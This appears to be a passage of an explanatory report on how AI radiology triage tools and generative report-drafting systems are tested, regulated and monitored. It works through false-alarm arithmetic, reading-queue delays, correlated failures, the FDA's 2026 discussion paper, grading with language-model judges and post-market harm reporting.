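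The eleven specificities in the FDA's summary range from 95.7% to 99.3%. The summary gives no figure for whole scans, but the model would flag about 24% of healthy scans if its errors on different conditions were independent, and only 4.3% if they overlapped completely. At a hospital that does 40 scans a day, four of them showing one of the conditions, that would mean eight or nine false alarms a day at the 24% rate and one or two at the 4.3% rate. About 31% of flagged scans would show a listed condition at the higher rate, and about 72% at the lower.

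The choice of settings matters about as much. If errors were independent, 56% of healthy scans would get false flags at the alternative settings that favour sensitivity, and 3.5% would at those that favour specificity. The latter settings also lower average sensitivity from 97% to 92%. The 3.5% is uncertain because it relies on seven outputs that had no false alarms in about 135 scans each. An output with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would have about an even chance of producing none in that many scans.

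The more findings a system checks for, the higher the specificity each check needs. At 98% per check, a system that looked for 54 diseases would flag 66% of healthy scans if its errors were independent, and one that looked for 124 would flag 92%. To keep the share at 5%, each of eleven checks would need a specificity of 99.5%, and each of 124 would need 99.96%. A test with 140 negative scans can't confirm either figure, because one false alarm lowers the measured specificity to 99.3%. Measuring the share of healthy scans flagged by any check is easier. A hospital that ran the software silently on 1,000 healthy scans could measure a rate of 24% to within about three percentage points, whether it was testing one product or eleven.

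### The claim of ten times fewer false alerts

Aidoc has worded its claim about false alerts in two ways. Aidoc's (2026) announcement of the clearance compares the model with unnamed "best-in-class, single-condition solutions". The product's web page, *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, compares it with "prior generation point solutions", which could be much older and weaker. The announcement cites only the FDA clearance, and the FDA's summary compares the model with the dissection tool on alert speed but not on false alerts.

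Clearance documents for other triage tools allow a rough check. Four FDA scientists averaged the published results of 24 single-condition tools in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a study of reading queues. Figures for two of Aidoc's own single-condition tools come from Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* and Innolitics' page on the rib fracture tool.

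| Product | Specificity | False alarms per 100 scans without the finding | Compared with the eleven-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, eleven findings (average) | 97.6% | 2.4 | |
| Aidoc, rib fracture | 95.1% | 4.9 | 2.0 times as many |
| 12 tools for bleeding in the brain (average) | 93.4% | 6.6 | 2.7 times |
| Aidoc, aortic dissection | 92.8% | 7.2 | 3.0 times |
| 12 tools for a blocked large artery in the brain (average) | 91.4% | 8.6 | 3.5 times |

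On these figures, the newer model does better by a factor of 2 to 3.5. That estimate is uncertain because the makers tested on different scans and some of these diseases are harder to detect than others.

Aidoc could reach a tenfold reduction in false alarms by comparing different settings. At its most specific settings, the model raises 0.3 false alarms per 100 scans for each finding, over 20 times fewer than the dissection tool at its default setting. But the dissection tool also has a more specific setting, which raises 2.3 false alarms per 100 scans, about seven times the model's rate.

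Counting the scans flagged, rather than individual findings, could also produce a large factor. Eleven independent tools as specific as the dissection tool would flag 56% of healthy scans. If the new model's false alarms overlapped completely, it would flag 4.3%, lower by a factor of 13. If they were independent, it would flag 24%, less than half as many as the separate tools. Aidoc could settle much of this by publishing the share of healthy scans that the new model flags.

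The announcement also gives a sensitivity of "up to 98.5%" and a specificity of "up to 99.7%". Aidoc (2025) had explained in an earlier release that these come from different settings, one that maximizes sensitivity and one that maximizes specificity. A hospital can't have both at once, because at the settings that give an average sensitivity of 98.5%, average specificity is 92.8%, no better than the dissection tool's.

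### False alarms and conflicting answers in practice

Commercial chest tools have had more testing on ordinary patients, and some raise far more false alarms than any of the products above. Even a tool with a narrow task can raise many. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* tested a single-task tool on 5,722 consecutive X-rays from a British centre. Measured against the radiologists' reports, the tool had a specificity of 83.2% and a positive predictive value of 5.5%, so only about one flag in 18 was right. In 70% of the false alarms, the software had mistaken normal anatomy for an abnormality.

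Products that look for several findings vary just as much. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* found that one such product had a specificity of 98% in primary care but a sensitivity of only 48%. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues, 2023) tested a Siemens product on 499 X-rays. The product found 83% of lung lesions, compared with 52% in the radiologists' written reports, and also did better on two other findings, but it raised more false alarms. A hospital that compared these two products only on false alarms would choose the one that missed about half of the abnormalities.

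Radiologists have to sort the real findings from the rest. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-ray software in clinical use, the software alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists did when using it. The radiologists must therefore have rejected at least 41% of its findings. If they had accepted them all, some patients might have had an unnecessary CT scan or even a chest tube for a collapsed lung they didn't have.

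People who reject most alerts may start to reject correct ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. That concern seems reasonable when only one flag in 18 is correct. But these studies counted the software's mistakes and didn't track how radiologists' responses changed over months of use, so they can't show how many false alarms are too many.

AI tools can be less reliable on complicated scans. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* tested two commercial nodule detectors on chest CT scans from 102 patients. The detectors made 5.3 to 8.0 false marks per scan, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 for the radiologists, and they performed worse on scans with several nodules. If triage tools behave similarly, fewer healthy people will get a false flag than if errors were spread evenly, but the outputs will be least reliable for the sickest patients.

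Two tools can also give conflicting answers about the same finding. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial products on the same 1,707 X-rays, using CT scans taken within days to check their answers. Experts could see 1,981 abnormalities on the X-rays, more than one per image on average. One product was more sensitive to fractures, nodules and fluid around the lung, while the other was more specific for all three.

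A hospital that ran two tools for the same finding would often see only one of them flag a scan, and would need a rule for such cases. Suppose each tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. Acting when either tool flags a scan raises sensitivity to 99% but lowers specificity to 81%. Acting only when both flag it raises specificity to 99% but lowers sensitivity to 81%. Neither maker's clearance covers the combined rule, so the hospital would have to test it. A multi-finding model avoids this conflict because it gives one answer for each finding, although that answer may be wrong.

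### Competition for the top of the reading list

False alarms also affect patients whose scans no tool flagged. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) used a queueing model to estimate how much time a single triage tool saves patients with its target disease. Mastrianni and colleagues later extended the model to several tools and diseases, and included patients with emergencies that no tool is designed to detect.

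In a simulation, a radiologist read brain scans, taking 30 minutes per scan on average. Some patients had a blocked artery, and others had one of two kinds of bleeding, subdural (under the brain's outer covering) or subarachnoid (in the fluid-filled space around the brain). When a tool flagged only blocked arteries, patients with blocked arteries were seen sooner, but patients with subdural bleeding waited longer. Blocked-artery patients saved the most time when the tool falsely flagged about 20% of scans, and at that rate the average delay for subdural bleeding was under 15 minutes. With more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

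Adding a second tool, for subdural bleeding, turned that delay into a time saving and delayed patients with blocked arteries very little. But patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which neither tool covered, were significantly delayed. If the subdural tool raised enough false alarms, these patients also began to benefit, because it flagged some of their scans by mistake.

The team also compared two ways of ordering flagged scans. The hospital can move them all to the front in order of arrival, or rank them by the urgency of the suspected condition. Ranking generally saved more time for patients with the most urgent condition but delayed others slightly more. A company that sells one model could build the ranking into it. With a bundle, the hospital would have to agree on a ranking that works across several makers' alerts.

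The same kind of calculation works for the eleven abdominal findings. Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average, is busy 80% of the time, and finishes each scan before opening the next. If f is the share of scans flagged, the average waits are:

```
flagged scans   = 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8 × f)
unflagged scans = wait for flagged scans / (1 − 0.8)
```

One scan in ten shows a listed condition, and the software catches 97% of those.

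| Healthy scans falsely flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No software | | 40 minutes |
| 4.3% | 9 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 24% | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 56% | 15 minutes | 77 minutes |

Even with false flags on 56% of healthy scans, flagged patients are seen much sooner than they would be without software. Nearly all the added delay falls on unflagged patients, whose wait almost doubles. Most of them can safely wait, but they include patients with the 3% of listed emergencies that the software missed, and all patients with unlisted emergencies who didn't get a false flag. An inflamed pancreas, for example, is on neither Aidoc's list of eleven nor its wider list of 14. A longer list would help such patients if the added checks were specific enough. A hospital that tracked only flagged patients' waiting times would consider all three versions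 of the software successful.

Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to confirm their results for several tools, although researchers had checked the single-tool version against real waiting times. They also assumed that the tools made errors independently. If false alarms overlap, fewer scans move ahead in the queue and the delays are shorter.

### Outputs that fail together

Missed cases can overlap too. In Grampian, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled one AI tool's recall rate. A similar change to a CT scanner could affect the shared part of an eleven-finding model and so alter every output at once.

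Suppose that each output has a 5% chance per year of becoming useless after such a change. Eleven separate tools that fail independently have a 43% chance of at least one failure during the year, and almost no chance of all failing. One model whose outputs all fail together has a 5% chance of losing all eleven. The average number of failed outputs is 0.55 a year in both cases, and the risk to a patient who has only appendicitis is also the same.

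A single model may make a serious fault easier to spot, because staff would probably notice quickly if alerts for eleven conditions doubled or stopped on the same day. In a bundle, a tool for a rare condition could stop working months before anyone missed its alerts. But the bundle is safer against a complete loss, since a hospital that has to switch off its only model loses all its cover until the maker repairs it.

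Real products fall between these extremes. When da Silva and colleagues tested one chest X-ray model on outside images, its sensitivity rose for some findings and fell sharply for others, so outputs with a shared base don't have to fail in the same direction. Separate tools aren't fully independent either, since a new scanner affects the images they all receive at once. They may also share public training scans, or be adapted from the same foundation model, as some of Aidoc's narrow tools were.

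The study of two commercial nodule detectors gives indirect evidence of shared weaknesses. The software did poorly on scans with several nodules, nodules near the centre of the chest, and large masses. The radiologists had more trouble with faint, hazy nodules. A radiologist may therefore be a better backup for either detector than the other detector would be.

Researchers can measure this overlap by counting the cases that both tools miss. The two detectors found 80.2% and 89.2% of the nodules. If their misses were independent, the share missed by both would be about 2%. If the weaker detector also missed every nodule that the better one missed, the share would be about 11%. A hospital that wants a second tool as a safety net needs to know this share as well as each tool's sensitivity.

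### The same model at many hospitals

Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all grow one crop and can lose it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied decisions such as hiring and lending. They proved that a group's decisions can get worse overall when every member adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each member alone. This can happen without any sudden failure.

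Their result doesn't transfer directly to radiology, because employers compete for the same applicants and hospitals don't choose among patients in that way. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) offers a closer parallel. It examined whether systems with shared parts repeatedly reject the same people. Sharing training data tended to make this worse, but the results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses the term "component sharing hypothesis" for the general idea that wide use of the same foundation model or training data leads to more systematic exclusion.

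If hospitals use the same software, it can miss a patient's disease at every one of them. Suppose a small hospital's tool misses 5% of appendicitis cases, and a patient with appendicitis is later transferred and scanned again. If the second hospital uses an equally good tool with independent errors, the chance that both miss the disease is 0.25%. If it uses the same tool and the two scans look alike, the chance could be close to 5%. Radiologists read the scans at both hospitals, so the patient isn't relying on software alone, but using the same tool again would add little.

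Aidoc says more than 1,600 medical centres use its products. A hospital may therefore share a foundation model with many of the hospitals that send it patients, whether it buys one broad model or a bundle. A bundle protects against shared failures only if its tools were developed separately, and a hospital can't judge that from the number of products it has bought. It would have to ask each maker which foundation model and training data it used, since the public FDA documents may not include either.

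## Testing a system whose outputs cannot be listed in advance

A hospital can estimate how often eleven yes-or-no outputs will be wrong, separately or together, because it knows what the eleven outputs are. A system that drafts the whole radiology report has no fixed list of outputs. For a patient with severe abdominal pain, its draft might contain a dozen sentences about the appendix, the liver, an old hip fracture and a small nodule at the base of one lung. Any sentence could be wrong, and the draft could also omit something it should include.

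### Where a per-finding test stops working

Testers can still use part of the method that worked for Aidoc's eleven findings. They could collect 140 scans that show appendicitis, have the system draft a report on each, and count the drafts that report it. But they need a rule for deciding which drafts count. Suppose 126 drafts report appendicitis plainly, ten contain a hedge such as "early appendicitis is difficult to exclude", and four don't mention it. Sensitivity is 90% if the hedged drafts count as misses and 97% if they count as hits.

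Specificity is harder to measure. For one finding, testers can count the scans that don't show it. For a whole report, they would need to count the conditions that the system correctly left out, and that number depends on how many conditions they choose to list. They could instead count false statements per report, much as testers of detection software count false marks per scan. But a system can lower that count by writing less, so testers must count omissions too. This requires an expert to decide what each report should have included, and experts may disagree about whether to mention a harmless kidney cyst.

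A fixed-list model can raise false alarms only for conditions on its list, but an open-ended system can invent almost any finding, such as a gallstone in a patient whose gallbladder has been removed. Developers call these errors hallucinations or confabulations, and Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that they may look authentic to users. A radiologist can check an invented gallstone against the image, but an omitted finding leaves nothing in the report to check. In the 2004 mammography trial, readers who had computer prompts did worst on the cancers that the software had failed to mark. That software marked images rather than writing text, so the trial is only indirect evidence about draft reports.

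The output can also change from one run to the next. Suppose a system mentions lung nodules in 80% of the drafts that should include one. It might miss the same 20% of nodules every time, or it might detect every nodule but mention each one in only 80% of drafts. Testers who run each scan once will measure 80% in both cases. If they run each scan twice, the two drafts will never disagree about a nodule in the first case but will disagree on 32% of scans in the second. A hospital that generated two drafts and kept every finding that appeared in either would raise sensitivity to 96% in the second case but leave it at 80% in the first.

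A system can answer a question about a scan correctly and still leave out a serious finding. A radiologist who looks for appendicitis and notices a mass in the kidney will report it, but a system could report only on the appendix. A test that grades only the answer to the question would count this as a success. If 20 of 200 test scans also showed a serious condition unrelated to the question, the system could mention only four of those 20 and still score 97% on the questions. To catch these omissions, testers have to grade each answer against the whole scan. They also have to vary the question, since a misleading prompt can change a model's diagnosis.

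Testing a sample of requests gives a partial answer. If testers try 3,000 typical requests and none produces a dangerous error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar requests is below about one in 1,000. In a department that performs 40 scans a day, that rate would still allow up to about 15 dangerous drafts a year. The result also doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the sample.

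### Report drafters without a clearance

The FDA has given breakthrough designations to the report drafters from Aidoc and Harrison.ai and, according to MedTech Dive, to two other tools. One is a similar product from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice. The other, from Modella AI, analyses pathology images and clinical data. None of the four has clearance yet.

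One clearance outside radiology is harder to classify. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product for following up patients between visits, through the 510(k) route in December 2025, including its large language model function. Nine months later, the government told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no generative device. Both statements could be true, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as conversing with the patient but following a fixed protocol.

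A radiology company could copy that design. A model with a fixed list of outputs would identify the findings on a scan, and a language model would turn them into sentences. Testers could then check every sentence against the list, and the figures for each finding would still apply. But the system could not report a nodule if nodules were not on the list, and reporting unlisted findings is much of the reason for wanting an open-ended system.

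Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are focusing on uses that don't trigger device rules until the FDA clarifies what it needs. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, considers guidance specific to generative AI helpful but not critical.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is the most detailed official document on this problem. The agency released the 30-page discussion paper on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public.

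The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no rules and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect from device makers. It also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm points to the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, from 2019, which led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years later. A company with a report-drafting tool ready today would have to apply under the existing rules.

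The FDA has traditionally evaluated software by testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the agency wrote, the range may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

#### The risk grid

The agency would first place each function of a product on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it: giving information without directing the user, directing the user towards an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other axis measures how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. These are some of the FDA's own examples:

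| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to seek emergency care for chest pain |
| Acts | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke |

The FDA would judge a function by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction wouldn't make it less directive. The agency is also considering a higher risk rating for measurements that users can't check themselves and for products that patients use directly, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer.

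A report drafter doesn't have an obvious place on this grid. It gives information to a radiologist, who can look at the scan and correct the draft. But Crowell & Moring count assigning a diagnosis as one of the actions, and a draft that ends with "acute appendicitis" comes close to doing that. The risk also depends on who reads the draft. The same software is more dangerous if an emergency doctor acts on the draft before a radiologist has signed it.

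Covington notes that the FDA also doesn't explain how much testing each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

#### Ten things to benchmark

Makers would then run the product through a large number of test cases without involving patients, a step the FDA calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists the ten elements the agency proposes. The right-hand column below illustrates each one with a system that drafts abdominal CT reports, an example that is not part of the FDA's proposal.

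| Element | Possible test for a report drafter |
|---|---|
| Recognising and escalating emergencies | Does a burst bowel come first in the draft? |
| Staying within scope | Does it decline to report a knee scan but accept every suitable abdominal one? |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Does it express doubt when the appendix is hard to see? |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Does its advice on a lung nodule follow current guidelines? |
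| Gathering and analysing information | Does it keep looking after it finds one abnormality? |
| Quantities and measurements | Is the width of an aneurysm right, and in the right units? |
| Communication and comprehension | Will an emergency doctor understand the draft without trusting it too much? |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Do repeated runs give the same findings? |
| Performance in subgroups | Are drafts as accurate for older patients as for younger ones? |
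| Planning and acting over several steps | Does it ask a person before ordering another scan? |

A maker would choose the elements relevant to its product, and the last element applies only to systems that act through several steps. Several of the FDA's suggested checks, such as those for empathy, accents and emotional manipulation, suit a chatbot for patients better than software that reads scans. No element specifically covers finding disease on an image. For software that drafts reports, detection would presumably come under task fidelity and analysis, and it would need far more test cases than most of the other elements.

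The elements address some weaknesses of a per-finding test. Repeating runs and rewording requests would expose unstable outputs. The FDA would also count excessive refusals as failures, so a system couldn't pass by declining difficult scans. Testing whether a system keeps looking after the first abnormality would reveal some omissions, although someone would still have to know what was on the scan.

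Makers would have to fix their methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The experts who grade the outputs should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA is also considering a role for outside organisations, which could run benchmarks or maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If every maker used the same test and somebody published the scores, hospitals could compare report drafters directly. They can't compare Aidoc's and a2z's abdominal products this way, because the products were tested separately.

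A shared test would have to stay secret, because public tests lose their value. The FDA identifies three problems with public tests: the answers may have been in a model's training data, most models may score so highly that the test no longer separates them, or the cases may not resemble real patients. The first problem is a risk when radiology images from public collections are used to test any model trained on much of the internet.

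#### Five ways to confirm the result

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device will perform in real use. It therefore suggests adding clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics lists five methods in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- running the device on stored inputs from real patients
- shadow deployment, in which it works on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees the output
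- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge the device's output on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes with patients assigned at random

The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device. For a report drafter, the actors would be of little use, and shadow deployment is the same as the silent run in a hospital's acceptance test. Stored scans and silent runs would show how often a draft is wrong, but not how often the radiologist fails to correct it. Measuring that requires radiologists to edit real drafts in a reader study or a prospective study.

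#### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would test the device as users will receive it, not the foundation model on its own. A company can substantially change a system's behaviour through its instructions to the model, the documents it lets the model consult and the filters it applies to the output. Two report-drafting tools built on the same foundation model could therefore differ enough that one should be accepted and the other rejected. For the same reason, a high score by GPT-5.4 or a newer general model on a radiology exam couldn't replace a test of the product that contains it.

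The rule is difficult for companies that rent their foundation model from another developer, because they have to prove that the finished device is safe but may not know how the developer trained the model or when it will change. As a remedy, the FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, which the developer would submit to the agency in confidence and device makers could cite with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this is similar to how a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules.

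A file could cover the model's design, training data sources, known failures, results for different groups of patients and any promise to announce updates, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA recognises that developers may have little incentive to take part and asks what would make the scheme useful. Even a full set of files would help reviewers more than hospitals, because the FDA would keep the contents confidential.

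### Grading free text

Grading a benchmark of 10,000 draft reports would take radiologists a long time. The FDA may accept a language model as the grader if it meets the same standard of independence as a human expert. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work to device makers, has campaigned for the idea since 2024. It suggests having people annotate perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 reports and using those to train a model that grades the rest.

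A fairly accurate judge can still give a misleading result when errors are rare. Suppose 3% of drafts contain a serious error and the judge correctly classifies 95% of both good and bad drafts. Out of 10,000 drafts, it will catch 285 of the 300 bad ones but also reject 485 of the 9,700 good ones. The measured error rate will be 7.7% instead of 3%, and only 37% of the rejected drafts will contain a serious error. Testers can correct the overall rate if radiologists check a random sample of the judge's decisions, but this won't account for errors that both the judge and the radiologists miss. A judge built on the same foundation model as the device might well overlook the same things as the device, which is a good reason for the FDA's insistence on independence.

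The FDA must also decide what score is good enough. Many scans have no single correct report, so the agency suggests comparing the device with doctors. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options for this comparison: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

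Comparing a device with a typical radiologist is quite different from comparing it with a panel. If three radiologists are each right about 90% of cases and make their errors independently, the majority view will be right about 97%. A device that is right 93% of the time would then be more accurate than the typical radiologist but less accurate than the panel. If testers also used the panel's consensus as the answer key, no device could do better than the panel. Testers could instead compare a doctor working with the device against a doctor working alone, which seems the best match for a device that drafts reports for a radiologist to edit.

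The FDA acknowledges that such comparisons may not fit the usual ways of calculating a study's size, and it asks for advice. One rough calculation is possible. Suppose radiologists and the device each miss 5% of serious findings, including 2% that both miss. The maker wants to show that the device's miss rate is no more than two percentage points higher than the radiologists'. With a 95% confidence interval and an 80% chance of success, the number of serious findings it needs is:

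```
n = 7.84 × share missed by exactly one of them / margin²
  = 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.02²
  = about 1,180
```

That study is feasible, but it counts all serious findings equally. If only ten of the 1,180 were burst aneurysms, the device could miss half of them and still pass.

### An exam for software

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and models it loosely on how doctors qualify. According to Innolitics, the agency cites three articles in support: Patel and Blumenthal (JAMA Health Forum, 2026); a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (JAMA, 2026); and Freyer and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2025).

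Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary of two recent proposals of this kind. According to both, generative AI is too broad, changeable and opaque for current device rules to evaluate effectively. They would replace those rules with a system based on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. An AI that drafts radiology reports might first have to pass an exam on scans from unfamiliar hospitals, then have radiologists check its every draft for a period, and later retake the exam. Public reporting could be especially valuable to hospitals because makers now publish little of their evidence.

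The FDA borrows the exam, supervised practice and later checks from the licensing of doctors and would adapt them to device law, but it has not proposed a licence for devices. It reasons that nobody tests a medical student on every situation a doctor might meet, so it may be unreasonable to test a device on every possible input.

An exam can sample a small part of medicine because a doctor's skills tend to go together, but this may not be true of software. Someone who can recognise a blocked bowel and a ruptured spleen has had years of training that also covered the adrenal glands. A model's skills depend on its training data, which may contain many examples of one disease and few of another. The abdominal CT model that Zhang and colleagues tested did much better on the oesophagus than on the adrenal glands, and the X-ray tool that Shelmerdine and colleagues put through mock exams performed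 poorly mainly on bones and joints.

Radiologists have weak areas too, so they differ from models in degree, and neither study measured how closely radiologists' scores on different organs were correlated. A better test of the analogy would give the same varied cases to many radiologists and many models, then check how well scores on half the topics predicted scores on the other half in each group. If the prediction was much worse for models, they would need a longer and more varied exam than radiologists do.

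Other assumptions are easier to reject. A medical examiner can assume that a candidate can look at an X-ray. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights, but it accepted only text, so its pass was no evidence that it could read a scan. Examiners can also assume that a question's phrasing won't change a competent candidate's answer much. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on brain scans, a wrong suggestion cut its score by more than half. A wrong suggestion may sway a radiologist too, but few examiners would expect so large a drop.

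A system can pass a general exam overall while doing badly on some organs. Suppose an exam has 20 questions on each of ten organs and a pass mark of 80%. A system that gets 19 right on each of eight organs and four right on each of the other two scores exactly 80%. The examiners could require a pass on every organ, but 20 questions measure a true score of 90% only to within about 13 percentage points. Getting a reliable result for each organ would take about as many test cases as validating ten narrow tools, so a general exam would save little of that work.

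A mistaken pass also has larger consequences for a report drafter than for a radiologist. A poor radiologist who passes an exam reads scans at one or two hospitals, among colleagues who may notice the mistakes. A company could install a poor report drafter at hundreds of hospitals within months, and the drafter would tend to make similar mistakes at all of them.

Software can, however, be tested much more extensively than a person. Testers can give it 10,000 scans overnight, repeat each one five times, change the wording, add a false medical history, and do all of this again after every update. Human exams have to be short because people get tired and examiners' time is expensive. A regulator that copied their length as well as their structure would give up the main advantage of testing a machine.

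### Competing advice

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to the idea of competency because it thinks broad claims of competency could imply that a system has human-like abilities. It wants makers to test a device on the specific tasks it will perform and to report where it is reliable and where it isn't. Wang and colleagues similarly argue for regulating particular uses, and the uneven results for different organs support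 their argument.

In practice, the Chamber and the FDA may be closer than their language suggests. The Chamber would test tasks such as gathering patient information, forming an assessment and recognising when a case needs escalation. These nearly match several of the FDA's ten elements, and the FDA would already choose the elements to suit each product's intended use. The two organisations differ more over what a pass would mean. In the Chamber's view, a report drafter that passed would have shown only that it can do the tested tasks.

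The Chamber supports the two axes of the risk grid but finds the line between informing and directing unclear. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. A company might, for instance, remove the diagnosis from its draft reports to get a lower rating, even though any radiologist would reach the same diagnosis from the description of a swollen appendix.

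Healthcare providers are more concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for errors in the model itself, which a small hospital has little chance of finding, but less so for errors that arise from how a hospital uses the product, such as letting emergency doctors act on unsigned drafts. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

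According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion between regulators. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so it could be unclear which has authority over software that passed something like a medical exam.

The dispute over whether existing rules are enough began before the discussion paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency could already regulate generative products adequately, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

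The most technical criticism comes from Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, and validation shows that it meets its users' needs. Both require a specification, and Lenz finds nothing in the paper about how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz suggests the FDA should have dealt with that question before discussing risk and assessment methods.

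A specification for a system that drafts radiology reports might allow no more than one serious omission in 200 drafts. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker would need about 600 drafts with no serious omissions, or a larger number with a few. Someone would also have to decide before the test which omissions count as serious. Leaving out a burst aneurysm clearly would, but radiologists could disagree about leaving out a six-millimetre lung nodule in a patient who came in with appendicitis.

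## Monitoring, updates and recalls after clearance

A product that passes every test before it goes on sale can become less accurate later if a hospital replaces a scanner or begins treating different patients, or if the maker changes the software. Doctors may complain to the maker, which may then have to report the problem to the FDA or recall the product. Some hospitals audit their own tools or send results to a national registry. Complaints, event reports and recalls developed around physical devices, and they work less well for software that misses a disease without anyone noticing.

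### Reports of harm

American device makers must report to the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Reporting works well if part of an X-ray machine falls on a patient, because staff see it happen, know which machine was involved and can tell from one event that something is wrong.

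Reporting works less well when an appendicitis tool fails to flag a scan. If the radiologist finds the appendicitis, nobody has much reason to report the miss. If the radiologist misses it too, nobody knows until the patient gets sicker, and staff may never check what the software did. Even when somebody notices a miss, it is little evidence that the tool has got worse, because a tool with 95% sensitivity should miss one case in 20. Only a count over many patients can show that it has started to miss more.

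*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. The four most-reported types of product make up only 82% of the reports, which contradicts the paper's statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. Only two reports fall under QAS, an FDA product code for radiology triage software, so either those tools rarely fail or people rarely report their failures.

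The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 73% don't indicate whether a health professional made the report, and 32% have no date. These gaps are larger than in reports on medical devices in general. Without locations, investigators can't see whether a tool's failures cluster at hospitals with a particular scanner.

Some of the labels are misleading. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but the text of each report either says the death was unrelated to the device or gives no sign that the device was involved. In another case, a patient received a negative result from a heart-scan analysis, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury but traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

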